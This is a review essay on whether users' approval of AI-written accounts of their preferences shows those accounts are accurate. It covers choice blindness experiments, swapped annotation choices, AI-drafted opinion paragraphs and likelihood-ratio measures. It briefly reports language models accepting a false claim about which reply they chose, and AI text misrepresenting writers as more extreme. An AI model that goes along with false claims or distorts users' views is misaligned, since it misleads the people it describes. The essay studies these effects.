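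People can also give similar accuracy ratings to two accounts of themselves that disagree with each other. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had 33 people hold 20 short conversations with a language model, and a second model estimated five personality traits from the transcripts. The participants then completed a standard questionnaire on the same traits. They rated both sets of results about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, with no reliable difference on any trait. But the two sets of scores correlated only moderately, from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion.

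Suppose both methods are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated. If v is the correlation between each method's scores and people's true levels of a trait, the correlation r between the two methods is:

r = v × v

For agreeableness, v would be the square root of 0.38, or about 0.62, and for extraversion about 0.76. A method with these values may deserve a rating of 4 out of 5. But if one method is better than the other, the worse one must have values below these, and participants' ratings did not indicate which one was worse.

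People object more when they judge an account one point at a time. In the ASPECT study, 20 employees rated their own communication style, then reviewed the AI's ratings trait by trait alongside the messages they were based on. The AI's ratings matched theirs exactly on 23.8% of items, while random ratings would match on about 20%. In 411 reviews of single traits, participants agreed with the AI 141 times, kept their own rating over the AI's 142 times, settled on something in between 42 times, and adopted the AI's rating 31 times. The rest were unclear. Even so, participants generally found the profiles meaningful, and one called the AI's assessment of their personality at work better than their own.

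Giving one's own answer first doesn't seem to be enough to produce this many objections. Fell's participants also answered first and criticised particular answers during the interviews, but most still gave the agent as a whole the highest rating. As with Forer's sketch, people rated the whole more generously than its parts. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show that this explains their different results.

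All of these samples are small or unusual. Ten of Fell's 12 participants strongly approved of their agents, but even if the 12 had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with an approval rate anywhere from about 52% to 98%. Yun and colleagues' participants were 23 years old on average. The music listeners worked for the company that ran the study and probably know more about genres than most people.

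The wrong accounts in these studies were also fairly easy to reject. A stranger's music profile is likely to name the wrong genres, and an opposite persona disagrees with the person about almost everything. A real assistant's account is more likely to be right about most things and wrong about one or two. None of these researchers planted such an error. Fell used no wrong accounts for comparison, so nobody knows how participants would have rated another participant's agent. The agents gave such similar answers that many people might have approved of a stranger's.

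## Do people correct an AI that misstates their choice or opinion?

People should find it easier to correct a wrong statement about a choice they just made than a subtle error in a long profile. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with a task that AI developers pay annotators to do, which is to pick the better of two AI replies. Developers train models on these choices. Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs. After ten of the choices, participants had to explain in writing why they had picked that reply. Four of those times, the page showed the reply they had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

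Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. People in the 2005 face study objected to 13% of the swaps, so swapped text seems no easier to catch than swapped faces.

Participants had chosen between reply A and reply B, but the page left out the letter and showed only one of the two replies, so they could catch the swap only by remembering what they had read. Wu points out that professional annotation platforms often keep both replies on the screen. A travel assistant that tells a user "You value quiet over convenience" is more like Wu's page, because it usually doesn't show the bookings it based that on.

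Wu also counted an objection only if the participant wrote that this was not the reply they had chosen, and criticising the reply didn't count. Participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance, so many of the pairs were probably close, and many participants may not have cared much which reply they chose. All of them had approval ratings of at least 95% from earlier online work, and some may have been reluctant to tell an employer that its page was broken. The 9% figure therefore probably understates how often people would correct an error about something that matters to them.

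### What the explanations referred to

Wu had language models sort the 200 explanations by which reply they seemed to be about, then checked the results by hand. In 42 of them (21%), participants drew on the reply in front of them. One participant had chosen a reply that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by linking the name to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

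In 69 cases (34.5%), the explanation fitted the reply the participant had actually chosen. One participant praised the extra detail about what Columbus wanted to do, but the reply on the page didn't contain that detail. Another 71 explanations (35.5%), such as "Good response. I like it", could have applied to any reply. The remaining 18 were the objections.

Wu takes the 69 cases as a sign that participants remembered their choice but couldn't identify the swap. But they may just not have read the page, since they could explain a choice made a second earlier from memory and weren't asked to check the reply first. Some of the 69 may also be accidental matches, because both replies answered the same question. Wu could have estimated how many by sorting the explanations of ordinary choices in the same way and counting how often they seemed to fit the reply that wasn't on the page.

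Asking users why an AI's account of their preferences is right doesn't make their approval much more trustworthy, but their answers can record their actual preference and so reveal a mistake they didn't report. If a user approves "You value quiet over convenience" but explains that they like being able to walk to the station, the company has a reason to doubt its account.

### Does it matter whether people noticed?

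Twenty of the 50 participants (40%) showed some awareness of the swaps. Eleven objected at least once, and nine never objected but described the swap in a questionnaire at the end. Even the participants who described it left most of their own swaps uncorrected. As in Grassi and colleagues' experiments, some may have realized what had happened only when the questions prompted them to think back.

Wu argues that it is "immaterial for the pipeline" whether people missed the swaps or noticed them and said nothing, because annotation platforms record only which reply a person prefers. This is true of existing records, but the difference matters to a company that wants better ones, because making it easier to object helps only people who noticed the error.

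The argument also relies on the assumption that a missed swap puts a wrong label into the data. In ordinary annotation, the platform stores the reply the person clicked, and nobody replaces it afterwards. The 91% rate of uncorrected swaps therefore measures how often people let a false record of their choice stand, not how many labels are wrong. Wu's experiment is a better guide to preference accounts than to annotation, because in a preference account the assistant writes the record and the company treats the user's agreement as confirming it.

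Having an AI check the account in the user's place wouldn't avoid the problem. Wu calmly told fifteen language models that they had chosen the reply they had rejected, and six of them accepted this in 4% to 33% of cases. One model that had almost always objected accepted it 51.7% of the time when its earlier answer contained only a letter and no reasons.

### Confirming an AI's reading of one's own words

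In Wu's study, nobody asked participants whether the page was right. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which an AI asked people to check its interpretations of their answers. About 1,800 Americans took the survey in a chat window in July 2024, and the AI interpreted answers from a third of them as they went along. For example, when someone wrote a few words about the most important issue facing the country, the AI assigned the answer to a category, such as inflation, and asked whether that was correct. Three human coders later sorted a sample of 100 answers to each question into the same categories.

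Respondents confirmed far more of the AI's categories than the coders did:

| Question | Confirmed by respondents | Confirmed by coders | Wrong categories that respondents accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important issue | 95.9% | 79.7% | 80% |
| Whether the economy is good or bad | 96.2% | 90.9% | 58% |
| Reason for that view of the economy | 96.2% | 66.7% | 89% |
| Preferred news source | 93.0% | 60.9% | 82% |
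| Occupation | 91.8% | 77.9% | 63% |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes the coders were always right. For news sources, the coders rejected 39.1% of the AI's categories and respondents rejected 7%. Even if respondents rejected only categories that were wrong, they still accepted (39.1 − 7) / 39.1, or 82%, of the wrong ones.

The coders weren't always right. Someone who writes "prices" knows whether they meant rent or groceries, while a coder has to guess, so some of the gap between the two columns must reflect respondents' knowledge of their own meaning. But if respondents had been judging each category carefully, we would expect them to object much more often where the AI did badly. They confirmed 93% of its categories for news sources, where the coders thought it was right 61% of the time, and 96.2% for views of the economy, where the coders thought it was right 91% of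 the time. Respondents also chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while the coders used it for between 10% and 40% of answers.

Barari and colleagues attribute the gap to acquiescence bias, the tendency to answer "yes" to a question regardless of its content. They don't think it harmed the survey much. When respondents did object, they often moved to a neighbouring category, such as from jobs to inflation, and the share of answers in each category was similar to that in other versions of the survey. A pollster can tolerate individual errors if the totals are about right, but an assistant describing one user has no totals to rely on.

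People also answer differently when an AI has already suggested an answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labeled text in tasks where several answers were reasonable, some with an AI's suggestions and some without. Those who saw suggestions adopted them often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. They worked no faster but felt more confident. The AI also appeared to perform better when the researchers scored it against labels that people had made with its help. A company has the same problem if it measures the accuracy of an AI's account of users' preferences by whether users approve of it, because the account has influenced their answers.

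### Editing an opinion written by an AI

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how people correct AI text about their own views. Participants were asked to edit the text rather than approve it. In the main part of the study, 1,501 people in the UK each gave their views on three political proposals, such as making COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. For each proposal, the writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their main reasons in bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. An AI then wrote its own paragraph expressing the writer's opinion, using only the rating, only the bullet points or only the writer's paragraph.

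The researchers told writers to edit the AI's paragraph "until you feel that it reflects your opinion". Writers then chose whether they would use that version or their own to explain their view to someone. They edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, and their edits were smaller than the researchers had expected. They preferred the AI version in 63% of cases. In 52.1% of those, or about a third of all cases, they said that it reflected their opinion better than the paragraph they had written.

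For a third of the paragraphs, the AI received only a number representing the writer's opinion and had to supply every reason itself. Even if all the edits had been to these paragraphs, writers would have left about three in ten of them unchanged. Some of the reasons may have matched the writer's own, since people on the same side of an issue often argue alike. Writers could also check easily because they had just set out their own reasons in full, which might help them catch an error that a user who sees only a finished description would miss.

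Röttger and colleagues then showed the paragraphs to 10,017 readers, who didn't know that an AI had written any of them. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on average. When asked in general, about 69% of writers objected to an AI making them seem more extreme, and about 45% to one making them seem more moderate. They were much happier to have an AI make their writing clearer or more relevant.

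In a follow-up with 669 people, Röttger and colleagues found that none of three messages about how AI-assisted writing comes across changed how often people edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it. One group saw a pop-up warning that AI assistance can make people seem more extreme and less open to changing their minds. It appeared before they edited the paragraph and again before they chose between the two versions. A second group read that AI makes writing seem clearer and more relevant, a third read about all four effects, and a fourth saw no message.

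Each group had fewer than 200 writers, so a change of a few percentage points could have gone unnoticed. The warnings also didn't tell writers whether their own paragraph had the problem, or which sentence made them sound extreme. A writer could believe the warning, reread the paragraph and still see nothing to change.

### Did the AI misstate what the writers thought?

The readers' ratings don't by themselves show that writers approved paragraphs that misrepresented them, because a writer's own paragraph may have understated their view. Suppose a writer rates her agreement with a proposal at 80. Readers of her own paragraph guess 70 because she writes cautiously, and readers of the AI's version guess 78. The AI has made her seem more extreme, but it has also brought readers closer to what she thinks. If she had rated her agreement at 65, the AI's version would have taken readers further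 from her view.

Some of the evidence fits the view that writers were often right when they said the AI's version reflected their opinion better. The AI changed readers' impressions more when the writer's own text was weaker, as one would expect if it was partly making up for poor writing.

However, Röttger and colleagues also compared readers' impressions with what writers had reported about themselves, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. The change therefore can't have come only from the AI better expressing views that people had undersold. This result applies to the paragraphs as a whole, and the AI may still have represented some writers better. A reader can also get the wrong impression from a text that the writer agrees with line by line. A paragraph can leave out "I think" and "in most cases" and still contain no claim that its writer would reject, so someone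 checking it for false statements would find none to edit.

Another follow-up tested a way to make the AI exaggerate less. For some paragraphs, the system wrote several candidates and picked the one that a trained model predicted would seem closest in extremity to the writer's own text. These versions made writers seem 3.4 points more extreme, down from 7.4. But writers also preferred the AI version less often, in 48.8% of cases instead of 58.9%. A company that chose between the two systems by asking users which text they liked would keep the one that exaggerated more.

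Writers may have preferred the ordinary AI paragraphs because they made them seem clearer, more confident and more knowledgeable than the less extreme ones did, and not because they exaggerated. The writers were also choosing a text to explain their opinion to someone else. A user who approves an account of their preferences has less need for it to be eloquent, unless they are reading it partly for fun, as the Deezer employees were.

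### What a low edit rate means

Approving an account takes only a click, while editing one requires the user to find the error, decide what would be right and type it in. An edit gives the company more information than a "no" because it identifies the faulty statement and offers a replacement. But the extra work gives users a reason to leave errors alone. The 77% of AI paragraphs that writers didn't edit could include accurate ones as well as ones with errors that writers didn't notice or didn't think were worth fixing. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people might check more carefully if misrepresentation could have bad consequences for them.

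Writers may also leave a sentence alone because they have come to agree with it. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat and Naaman (2026) note that writing with AI assistance changed the opinions people held afterwards in recent experiments. An edit doesn't always mean the text was wrong, since people also rewrite accurate sentences that don't sound like them.

Edit rates depend heavily on who is editing. Doctors now use systems that listen to appointments and draft the notes, and *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) measured how much doctors changed those drafts. In the 960 notes with edit data, they typically changed 9% of the words, and they left about 15% of the notes untouched. But the average for individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Some of that range reflects specialty, since ear, nose and throat specialists changed far more than family doctors.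 Habit probably accounts for some of the rest. So if one user barely edited an AI's account of their preferences and another rewrote most of theirs, a company couldn't conclude that the first account was more accurate.

An edit rate is much easier to interpret when someone else knows what the errors are. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025), researchers checked 50 AI drafts of the notes that patients take home from an emergency department. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six doctors worked on that draft, and all but the least experienced removed the invented treatment. This is only one error, but the result shows whether people changed the part that was wrong, which a count of changed words can't show.

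People can evidently correct AI text well in some circumstances. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted medical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Doctors have professional reasons to be careful and can often check a draft against something definite, such as whether they put on a splint. A user checking "You value quiet over convenience" has neither advantage.

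The same review warns that omissions are harder to catch than false statements. It is also harder to decide whether an omission is an error. The emergency department researchers found six omissions in the AI's drafts, then checked the notes that the six doctors had written by hand for the same patients. In 21 of 36 cases, the doctor had left out the same thing, which suggests that it often hadn't seemed important enough to include. A user who approves an account that leaves out a preference may likewise have missed the gap, or may not have thought the preference was worth mentioning.

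## Does agreeing with an account change the preference it describes?

Checking whether an account describes a user's preference correctly makes sense only if the user already has that preference. Someone who has never weighed quiet against convenience may have no preference between them. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question rather than recalls from memory. Some of the earliest evidence for such preferences came from studies of gambling.

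### Preferences that depend on the question

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, had 261 male students choose between pairs of bets and later bid for each bet separately. One bet in each pair was more likely to win, and the other offered a bigger prize. Students who chose the safer bet often bid more for the riskier one.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also printed part of an interview with a student who had done this. Bet A gave him 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points, and otherwise he would lose 150. Bet B gave him 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points, and otherwise he would lose 100. On average, the two bets pay almost the same:

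Bet A: (11 × 1,600 − 25 × 150) / 36 ≈ 385 points

Bet B: (35 × 400 − 1 × 100) / 36 ≈ 386 points

The student chose B over A all three times he was offered the pair. But he bid 500, 650 and 550 points for A, and only 400 each time for B. An AI would conclude that he preferred B if it had seen only his choices, and A if it had seen only his bids.

In Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation, bidders start with the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, so the 1,600-point prize pulls up the bid for A. They found the same kind of reversal among gamblers in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*). In a later review, *The construction of preference* (1995), Slovic argued that asking people for their preferences often constructs those preferences and doesn't merely reveal them. He asked in what sense preferences exist if different ways of asking put the options in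 a different order.

The student made the same choice three times and gave the same bid for B three times, so his answers weren't arbitrary. A constructed preference can be quite repeatable as long as the question stays the same. Similarly, a traveller might always pick a quiet hotel over one by the station, but offer more money for the one by the station when asked to price each. An AI's account of the traveller's preferences adds another influence, because it supplies an answer along with the question.

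### Choosing the same face again

Choice blindness experiments can show whether accepting a false answer affects later ones. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated the card trick with 40 people, who chose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs. Participants explained six of their choices, three of them after a swap, and rated both faces. They then went through all the pairs again without any swaps.

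When the experimenter handed over the right face, people chose it again 93.3% of the time. After a swap, they stuck to their original choice only 56.6% of the time. When they hadn't noticed the swap, they stuck to it 43.8% of the time, so they were slightly more likely to choose the face they had originally turned down. This last figure may exaggerate the effect, since people may miss swaps mainly when they had only a slight preference. The comparison between 93.3% and 56.6% doesn't have this problem because it includes every swap, noticed or not.

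People might also have come to like the swapped-in face from looking at it longer. To test this, the researchers had 20 people hold one face from each of six pairs for ten seconds, without misleading them about which one they had chosen. They stuck to their original choice 78.3% of the time after holding the rejected face and 88.3% after holding the chosen one, a difference that could be due to chance. Another 20 people went through the usual trick without rating any faces. They stuck to their choice 83.3% of the time when there was no swap and about 62% when there was one.

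Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, suspected that the order of the ratings had produced some of these results. Participants in the first experiment always rated the face in their hand before the other one, and someone who wanted to save effort could give the first face a higher score and stay consistent later. This can't explain the shift among the people who gave no ratings, but it is a fair criticism of the other results.

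Taya and colleagues avoided the problem by having 32 people in Singapore rate each face separately, about six minutes after choosing. Twenty-five of them rated the faces again online about two weeks later. The table shows how much higher these 25 people rated the face they had really chosen than the one they had rejected, in standard deviations of their own ratings:

| | Minutes later | Two weeks later |
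|---|---|---|
| Explained the choice while seeing the right face | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Did not explain the choice | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained the choice while seeing the wrong face | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The swap had weakened people's preference for the face they chose, but two weeks later there was no sign of this. With so few people, a small lasting effect could have gone unnoticed. The first row suggests that people's real preferences grew stronger for a while after they explained them. A user who agrees with an accurate account and thinks about why it is right may likewise come to hold the preference more strongly.

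### Political opinions a week later

Political opinions should be harder to change than judgments about which of two strangers is more attractive, which few people care about for long. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments on political opinions, with 372 people in total. Participants used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 statements, such as that the state should take over schools from local councils. The tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had secretly moved to the other side of the scale. Participants read out each answer and said what it meant, and half of them also explained why they held that view. Everyone rated the issues again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

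Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. Across all altered answers, including the corrected ones, opinions moved about 12 points towards the false answer on a 100-point scale, compared with opinions on questions where the answer was not altered. A week later, about 5 points of this shift remained in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

Opinions shifted much more when people had accepted the false answer. Minutes later, about 70% of those opinions had switched sides, and after a week, 41% in one experiment and 47% in the other were still on the opposite side. For unaltered answers, the figure was never above 17%. But people had been less confident about the opinions for which they accepted a false answer, so some of those might have changed anyway.

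Strandberg and colleagues conclude that people changed their minds more if they had to explain the false answer. When people accepted a false answer, explaining it added about 10 points to the immediate shift in their views. But people who had to explain their answers also corrected more of the false ones, so those they did accept may have been on issues where their views were especially weak. Across all the false answers, both corrected and accepted, explaining added only about 3 points, which could easily be chance. People who talked for longer in support of a false answer also didn't change their minds more. It is therefore unclear whether asking users to explain why an account is right would make it more persuasive.

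Strandberg and colleagues don't think the participants were irrational. People often work out what they think partly from what they have said before, and these participants' memory of what they had said conflicted with the answer on the screen. Someone who trusted both equally would end up about halfway between them, which is roughly where people who accepted a false answer ended up a few minutes later.

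An AI's account is weaker evidence to users of what they prefer than a false answer presented as their own, since they know the account is someone else's description. But Strandberg and colleagues' participants saw each false answer only once and then went back to their ordinary lives for a week, whereas an assistant may repeat its account for years.

### Elections where votes moved and elections where they did not

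Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, went further and tried to change how people intended to vote. Shortly before Sweden's 2010 general election, they asked 160 people which coalition they supported and their views on 12 issues that divided the two sides. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly filled in another answer sheet that favoured the opposing coalition and stuck it over the original. These participants discussed an average of four altered answers each and corrected 22% of them.

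The experimenter and the participant then added up the answers to see which coalition they favoured. This total is more like an AI's account of someone's preferences than a single swapped photograph is, because it combines many answers into an overall position. Of the participants with altered answers, 92% accepted a total that contradicted their original position. Their voting intentions then moved an average of 15.9 points towards that total on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.7 points for participants with unaltered answers. One in ten switched coalitions, and another 19% became undecided.

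Hall and colleagues report that 48% of participants were willing to consider changing sides, but this includes the 12% who were undecided both before and after. The researchers revealed the trick immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the changes would have lasted until election day.

The result did not replicate in Argentina. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) adapted the experiment for the country's 2015 presidential election. The 56 people tested on the streets of Buenos Aires noticed 40% of the altered answers they had to justify, but none of those who had named a candidate switched to the other one. They mostly attributed this to strong feelings against the other party or said that the questions missed what their political beliefs were about.

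In a much larger online version, which 3,106 people completed, Rieznik and colleagues altered two of the four answers they showed to people in the main group. They then told participants that a "complex algorithm" had placed them closer to the candidate they did not intend to vote for, and used terms like "machine learning" to make this sound scientific. Only 5% of the main group changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of a control group whose answers were left alone, a difference well within chance. Even if the invented result caused every change, it persuaded very few people. The study could have missed smaller shifts, though, because it counted only changes of candidate, while the Swedish study measured movement along a scale.

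The Argentine participants also seem to have had doubts about the false answers they let stand. Among the 816 people who objected to neither altered answer, 60% were less confident in both than in their two real answers. Confidence averaged 74 out of 100 across all the altered answers people let stand, compared with 80 for similarly moderate real answers. If people were less sure of the false answers, it is less surprising that their votes stayed the same.

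In a US study, people readily accepted a false description of themselves without changing their preference between presidential candidates. Six weeks before the 2016 election, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues asked 122 people in New York to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as courage and experience (*Depolarizing American voters*, 2020). For just over half of the participants, the researchers secretly moved answers towards the middle of the scale, then told nearly all of this group that most of their answers were "open-minded". People in this group corrected only 12% of the altered answers they discussed, and 94% gave reasons for being open-minded. Yet they saw as large a gap in competence between the candidates as people whose answers had not been altered. In an online version, 498 participants corrected 41% of the altered answers, and again their overall preference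 didn't reliably change.

"Open-minded" is a flattering description, and Strandberg and colleagues suspect that people would have reacted differently to "wishy-washy". Some participants really had given mostly moderate answers. But the results show that people can endorse a description, and even argue for it, without the description affecting a closely related judgement.

It is hard to say why votes moved in Sweden and not in Argentina, since the studies also differed in campaign and method. Attachment to a party probably matters, because about half of the Swedes who weren't swayed mentioned their ideology or how they had voted before. In *Preference Change through Choice*, Johansson, Hall and Chater (2012), some of whom invented choice blindness, accept that certain preferences are too strong for any psychological trick to shift, and give the example of choosing a death sentence. A traveller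 who can't sleep with traffic outside the window is unlikely to forget this because an assistant writes that they value convenience, but someone who has never thought much about noise has less reason to resist that description.

### Can endorsing an account make it true?

If agreeing with an account can change the preference it describes, a wrong account might become right because the user agreed with it. Some philosophers go further and argue that a person's endorsement is part of what makes a description of their attitudes true.

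Richard Moran argues that people don't usually learn about their own attitudes by observing themselves. If you ask someone whether they believe it will rain, they think about the weather, not about their own mind. Similarly, a user who wonders whether she values quiet over convenience might consider whether a quiet room is worth a long walk from the station. If she decides it is, and stands by that decision, she does value quiet more. On this view, her answer has authority because it is her decision, not because she is good at detecting a fact about herself.

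Charles Taylor applies a similar idea to the values people care about most. People often begin with only a vague sense of what matters to them, and putting it into words partly shapes it. But Taylor thinks a description can also distort what the person was trying to express. His version is hard to dismiss because it gives endorsement a role in making a description true while allowing that people can be wrong about themselves.

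A user's agreement with an account can't make it true that she booked the quiet hotel on most of her past trips. Agreement more plausibly helps to settle what she values on reflection, which is also what a company finds hardest to check against its records.

But suppose she would have agreed just as readily if the assistant had written "You value convenience over quiet". Her "yes" then can't show which of the two she valued more before she read the sentence. Someone who agrees with Moran might reply that she had no such preference until she gave her answer, just as a new boat has no name until its owner picks one, even if the owner would have been equally happy with a different name.

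But if somebody suggests only *Heron*, and the owner would have accepted anything, that person has in effect named the boat. In the same way, an assistant that offers this user a single account decides what she ends up valuing. The company may then have a true description of her, but its assistant hasn't discovered anything about her, so her agreement is no evidence that it can tell what people prefer.

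In the experiments, endorsing an account also settled less than naming a boat does. The American voters called themselves open-minded and then compared the candidates much as before. The shift in the Swedish participants' opinions was still present a week later, but smaller than at first. Endorsing an account can make it true only if the endorsement affects the person's other judgements and its effect lasts beyond the conversation.

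Treating people's first answers as their true preferences and every later change as a mistake would be just as simplistic. Johansson and colleagues point out that people who choose the same face 93% of the time seem to have a settled preference, yet a single card trick undid much of it. It seems too strong to conclude that they never had a preference. People also missed about half the reversals in the survey of moral opinions, so the same reasoning would imply that about half of Swedes have no real views on the most prominent moral issues in the news.

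Strandberg and colleagues favour a middle position, in which people partly work out their preferences each time they need them, and some preferences take more working out than others. A person could then have enough of a preference to give the same answer twice, but not enough to resist false evidence about their earlier answer.

### Which endorsements should count

One compromise is to count endorsement only when people give it under suitable conditions. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want AI systems to distinguish value changes that people would endorse after further deliberation from those caused by outside pressure or manipulation. They warn that systems storing values as ordinary text can treat their own suggestions as proof of what a user values. After a long conversation, it is hard to tell what the user would have said unprompted from what they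 accepted when the system suggested it.

One condition is that the endorsement shouldn't depend on a deception. People in choice blindness experiments agreed with false answers because they thought the answers were their own, so their agreement doesn't meet this condition. A similar problem arises when a user believes that an assistant has analysed two years of her bookings, but it has actually guessed from her age and country.

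A user's agreement should depend on what the account says. She needs a real chance to consider the opposite account and reject it, because otherwise she might have agreed with either one.

If the account changes her mind, the new view should be an improvement by her own standards. Drawing on Taylor and the philosopher Ruth Chang, Edelman and colleagues suggest ways to recognise such an improvement. A new value may correct an error or fill a gap in an old one, or it may explain when each of two conflicting values should come first. For example, the user might realise that she has only ever wanted to arrive at meetings rested and on time, so she wants somewhere quiet when she has a free morning and somewhere near the station when she has an early train. This explains her bookings better than either "quiet over convenience" or its opposite.

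Finally, she should still hold the view after she has had time to think and is no longer looking at the sentence. A click on "that's right" meets hardly any of these conditions. Klingefjord and colleagues' interviews about past decisions come closer to meeting them.

Someone still has to decide when the conditions are met. Edelman and colleagues raise this problem for economists who count only the preferences people would have with "full information", since deciding how much information is enough requires a value judgement that can't be derived from the preferences. A company that decides how much reflection is enough could stop asking as soon as the user agrees.

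Even under ideal conditions, a user who thinks carefully about quiet and convenience might reach one conclusion after reading one account and a different conclusion after reading the opposite account, with equal care each time. The assistant could reasonably act on whichever conclusion she reached, but it couldn't claim that she had held it all along.

### When later behaviour matches the account

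Some of Fell's participants adopted their agent's view after reading it, so even if their later answers matched the agent's, that would not show the agent had understood them. A company that tried to avoid these difficulties by watching what users do after they approve an account could mistake the account's influence for its accuracy.

The 2013 face experiment gives an idea of how misleading such a match can be. Each swap in effect told people that they preferred a face they had just rejected. Without a swap, people switched to the rejected face in only 6.7% of their second choices. After a swap, they did so 43.4% of the time, and 56.2% of the time if they hadn't noticed it. A company that tested the claim against the second choices of people who hadn't noticed would find it right more often than not, although it was false every time the experimenter made it.

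Waiting for the effect to wear off might help if users saw an account only once. Even then, some of it might remain, since the shift in face preferences was gone after two weeks but part of the shift in political opinions was still there after one week. And if the assistant keeps listing quiet hotels first, each booking gives the user another reason to think of herself as someone who prefers quiet.

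Asking her later what she used to prefer may not help either. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people saw altered versions of their answers to a questionnaire and later had to report their original answers. When they had accepted an altered answer, 68% of their later reports had moved in its direction. For unaltered answers, only 19% of the reports differed from the original at all. Such memories don't always change, since people in the earlier study of altered sympathy ratings mostly remembered their original answers. But a company can't tell from a user's recollection alone whether her memory has changed, so it needs a record of her choices from before she saw the account.

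## How strong is the evidence from a "yes", and how can its strength be measured?

Suppose a company kept such records for some of its users, so it knows which of its accounts of their preferences are accurate before anyone reads them. It can then measure how often users approve accurate accounts and how often they approve inaccurate ones. It needs the second figure, called the false acceptance rate, to judge how much evidence a "yes" provides.

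### What a "yes" adds

The strength of a "yes" as evidence is its likelihood ratio:

Likelihood ratio = share of accurate accounts that users approve / share of inaccurate accounts that users approve

The strength of a "yes" can be measured as the rate at which users approve accurate accounts divided by the rate at which they approve inaccurate ones. If this ratio is 1, a "yes" is no evidence that an account is accurate. The higher the ratio, the stronger the evidence. The odds that an account is accurate after a "yes" are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

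In an invented example, the travel assistant writes accounts for 200 easygoing users and gets half of them right. These users approve 95% of the accurate accounts and 70% of the inaccurate ones, so the company collects 165 approvals, of which 95, or 58%, are for accurate accounts. A "yes" therefore raises the probability that an account is accurate from 50% to 58%. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.4.

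A "no" from these users is much stronger evidence than a "yes". They reject 5 accurate accounts and 30 inaccurate ones, so a "no" lowers the probability that an account is accurate from 50% to 14%.

Now suppose the assistant writes for 200 careful users, who also approve 95% of accurate accounts but only 20% of inaccurate ones. The likelihood ratio is 4.75, and a "yes" raises the probability of accuracy to 83%. Since both groups approve accurate accounts at the same rate, the difference in the strength of a "yes" comes entirely from how often they approve inaccurate ones. A company that only counts approvals never learns that rate.

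Real answers from Barari and colleagues' survey allow a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio. For news sources, respondents accepted at least 82% of the AI's wrong categories, so the ratio was at most about 1.2, even if they accepted every correct one. A "yes" therefore raised the probability that a category was right from 61% to no more than 65%. The coders made mistakes too, so the true ratio may have been higher.

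### What an approval rate leaves open

An overall approval rate mixes together how good the accounts are and how readily people approve bad ones. A company that finds 90% of its users clicking "that's right" could be in any of these positions:

| Accounts that are accurate | Accurate accounts approved | Inaccurate accounts approved | Overall approval | Approved accounts that are accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
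| 93% | 95% | 20% | 90% | 98% |
| 80% | 95% | 70% | 90% | 84% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% |

In the bottom row the assistant is nearly always wrong and its users agree with everything. Nothing in the 90% rules this out.

How often users accept a false account also depends on the kind of error. A company that tests its users with absurd accounts will measure a low rate that doesn't apply to the mistakes its assistant really makes.

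### Telling accounts apart and leaning towards "yes"

Users can have a high false acceptance rate because they can't tell accurate accounts from inaccurate ones, or because they say "yes" whenever they are in doubt. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that each account gives the user some sense of how well it fits. Accurate accounts feel like a better fit on average, but some inaccurate ones feel right and some accurate ones feel wrong. The user says "yes" when the sense of fit passes a threshold.

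Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas. If H is the share of accurate accounts that users approve and F is the share of inaccurate ones, then sensitivity, written d′, and response bias, written c, are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that users can't tell accurate accounts from inaccurate ones at all. A c of 0 means that they lean neither way, and a negative c means that they lean towards "yes". (Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning of c.)

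| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easygoing users | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.12 | −1.08 |
| Careful users | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2.49 | −0.40 |

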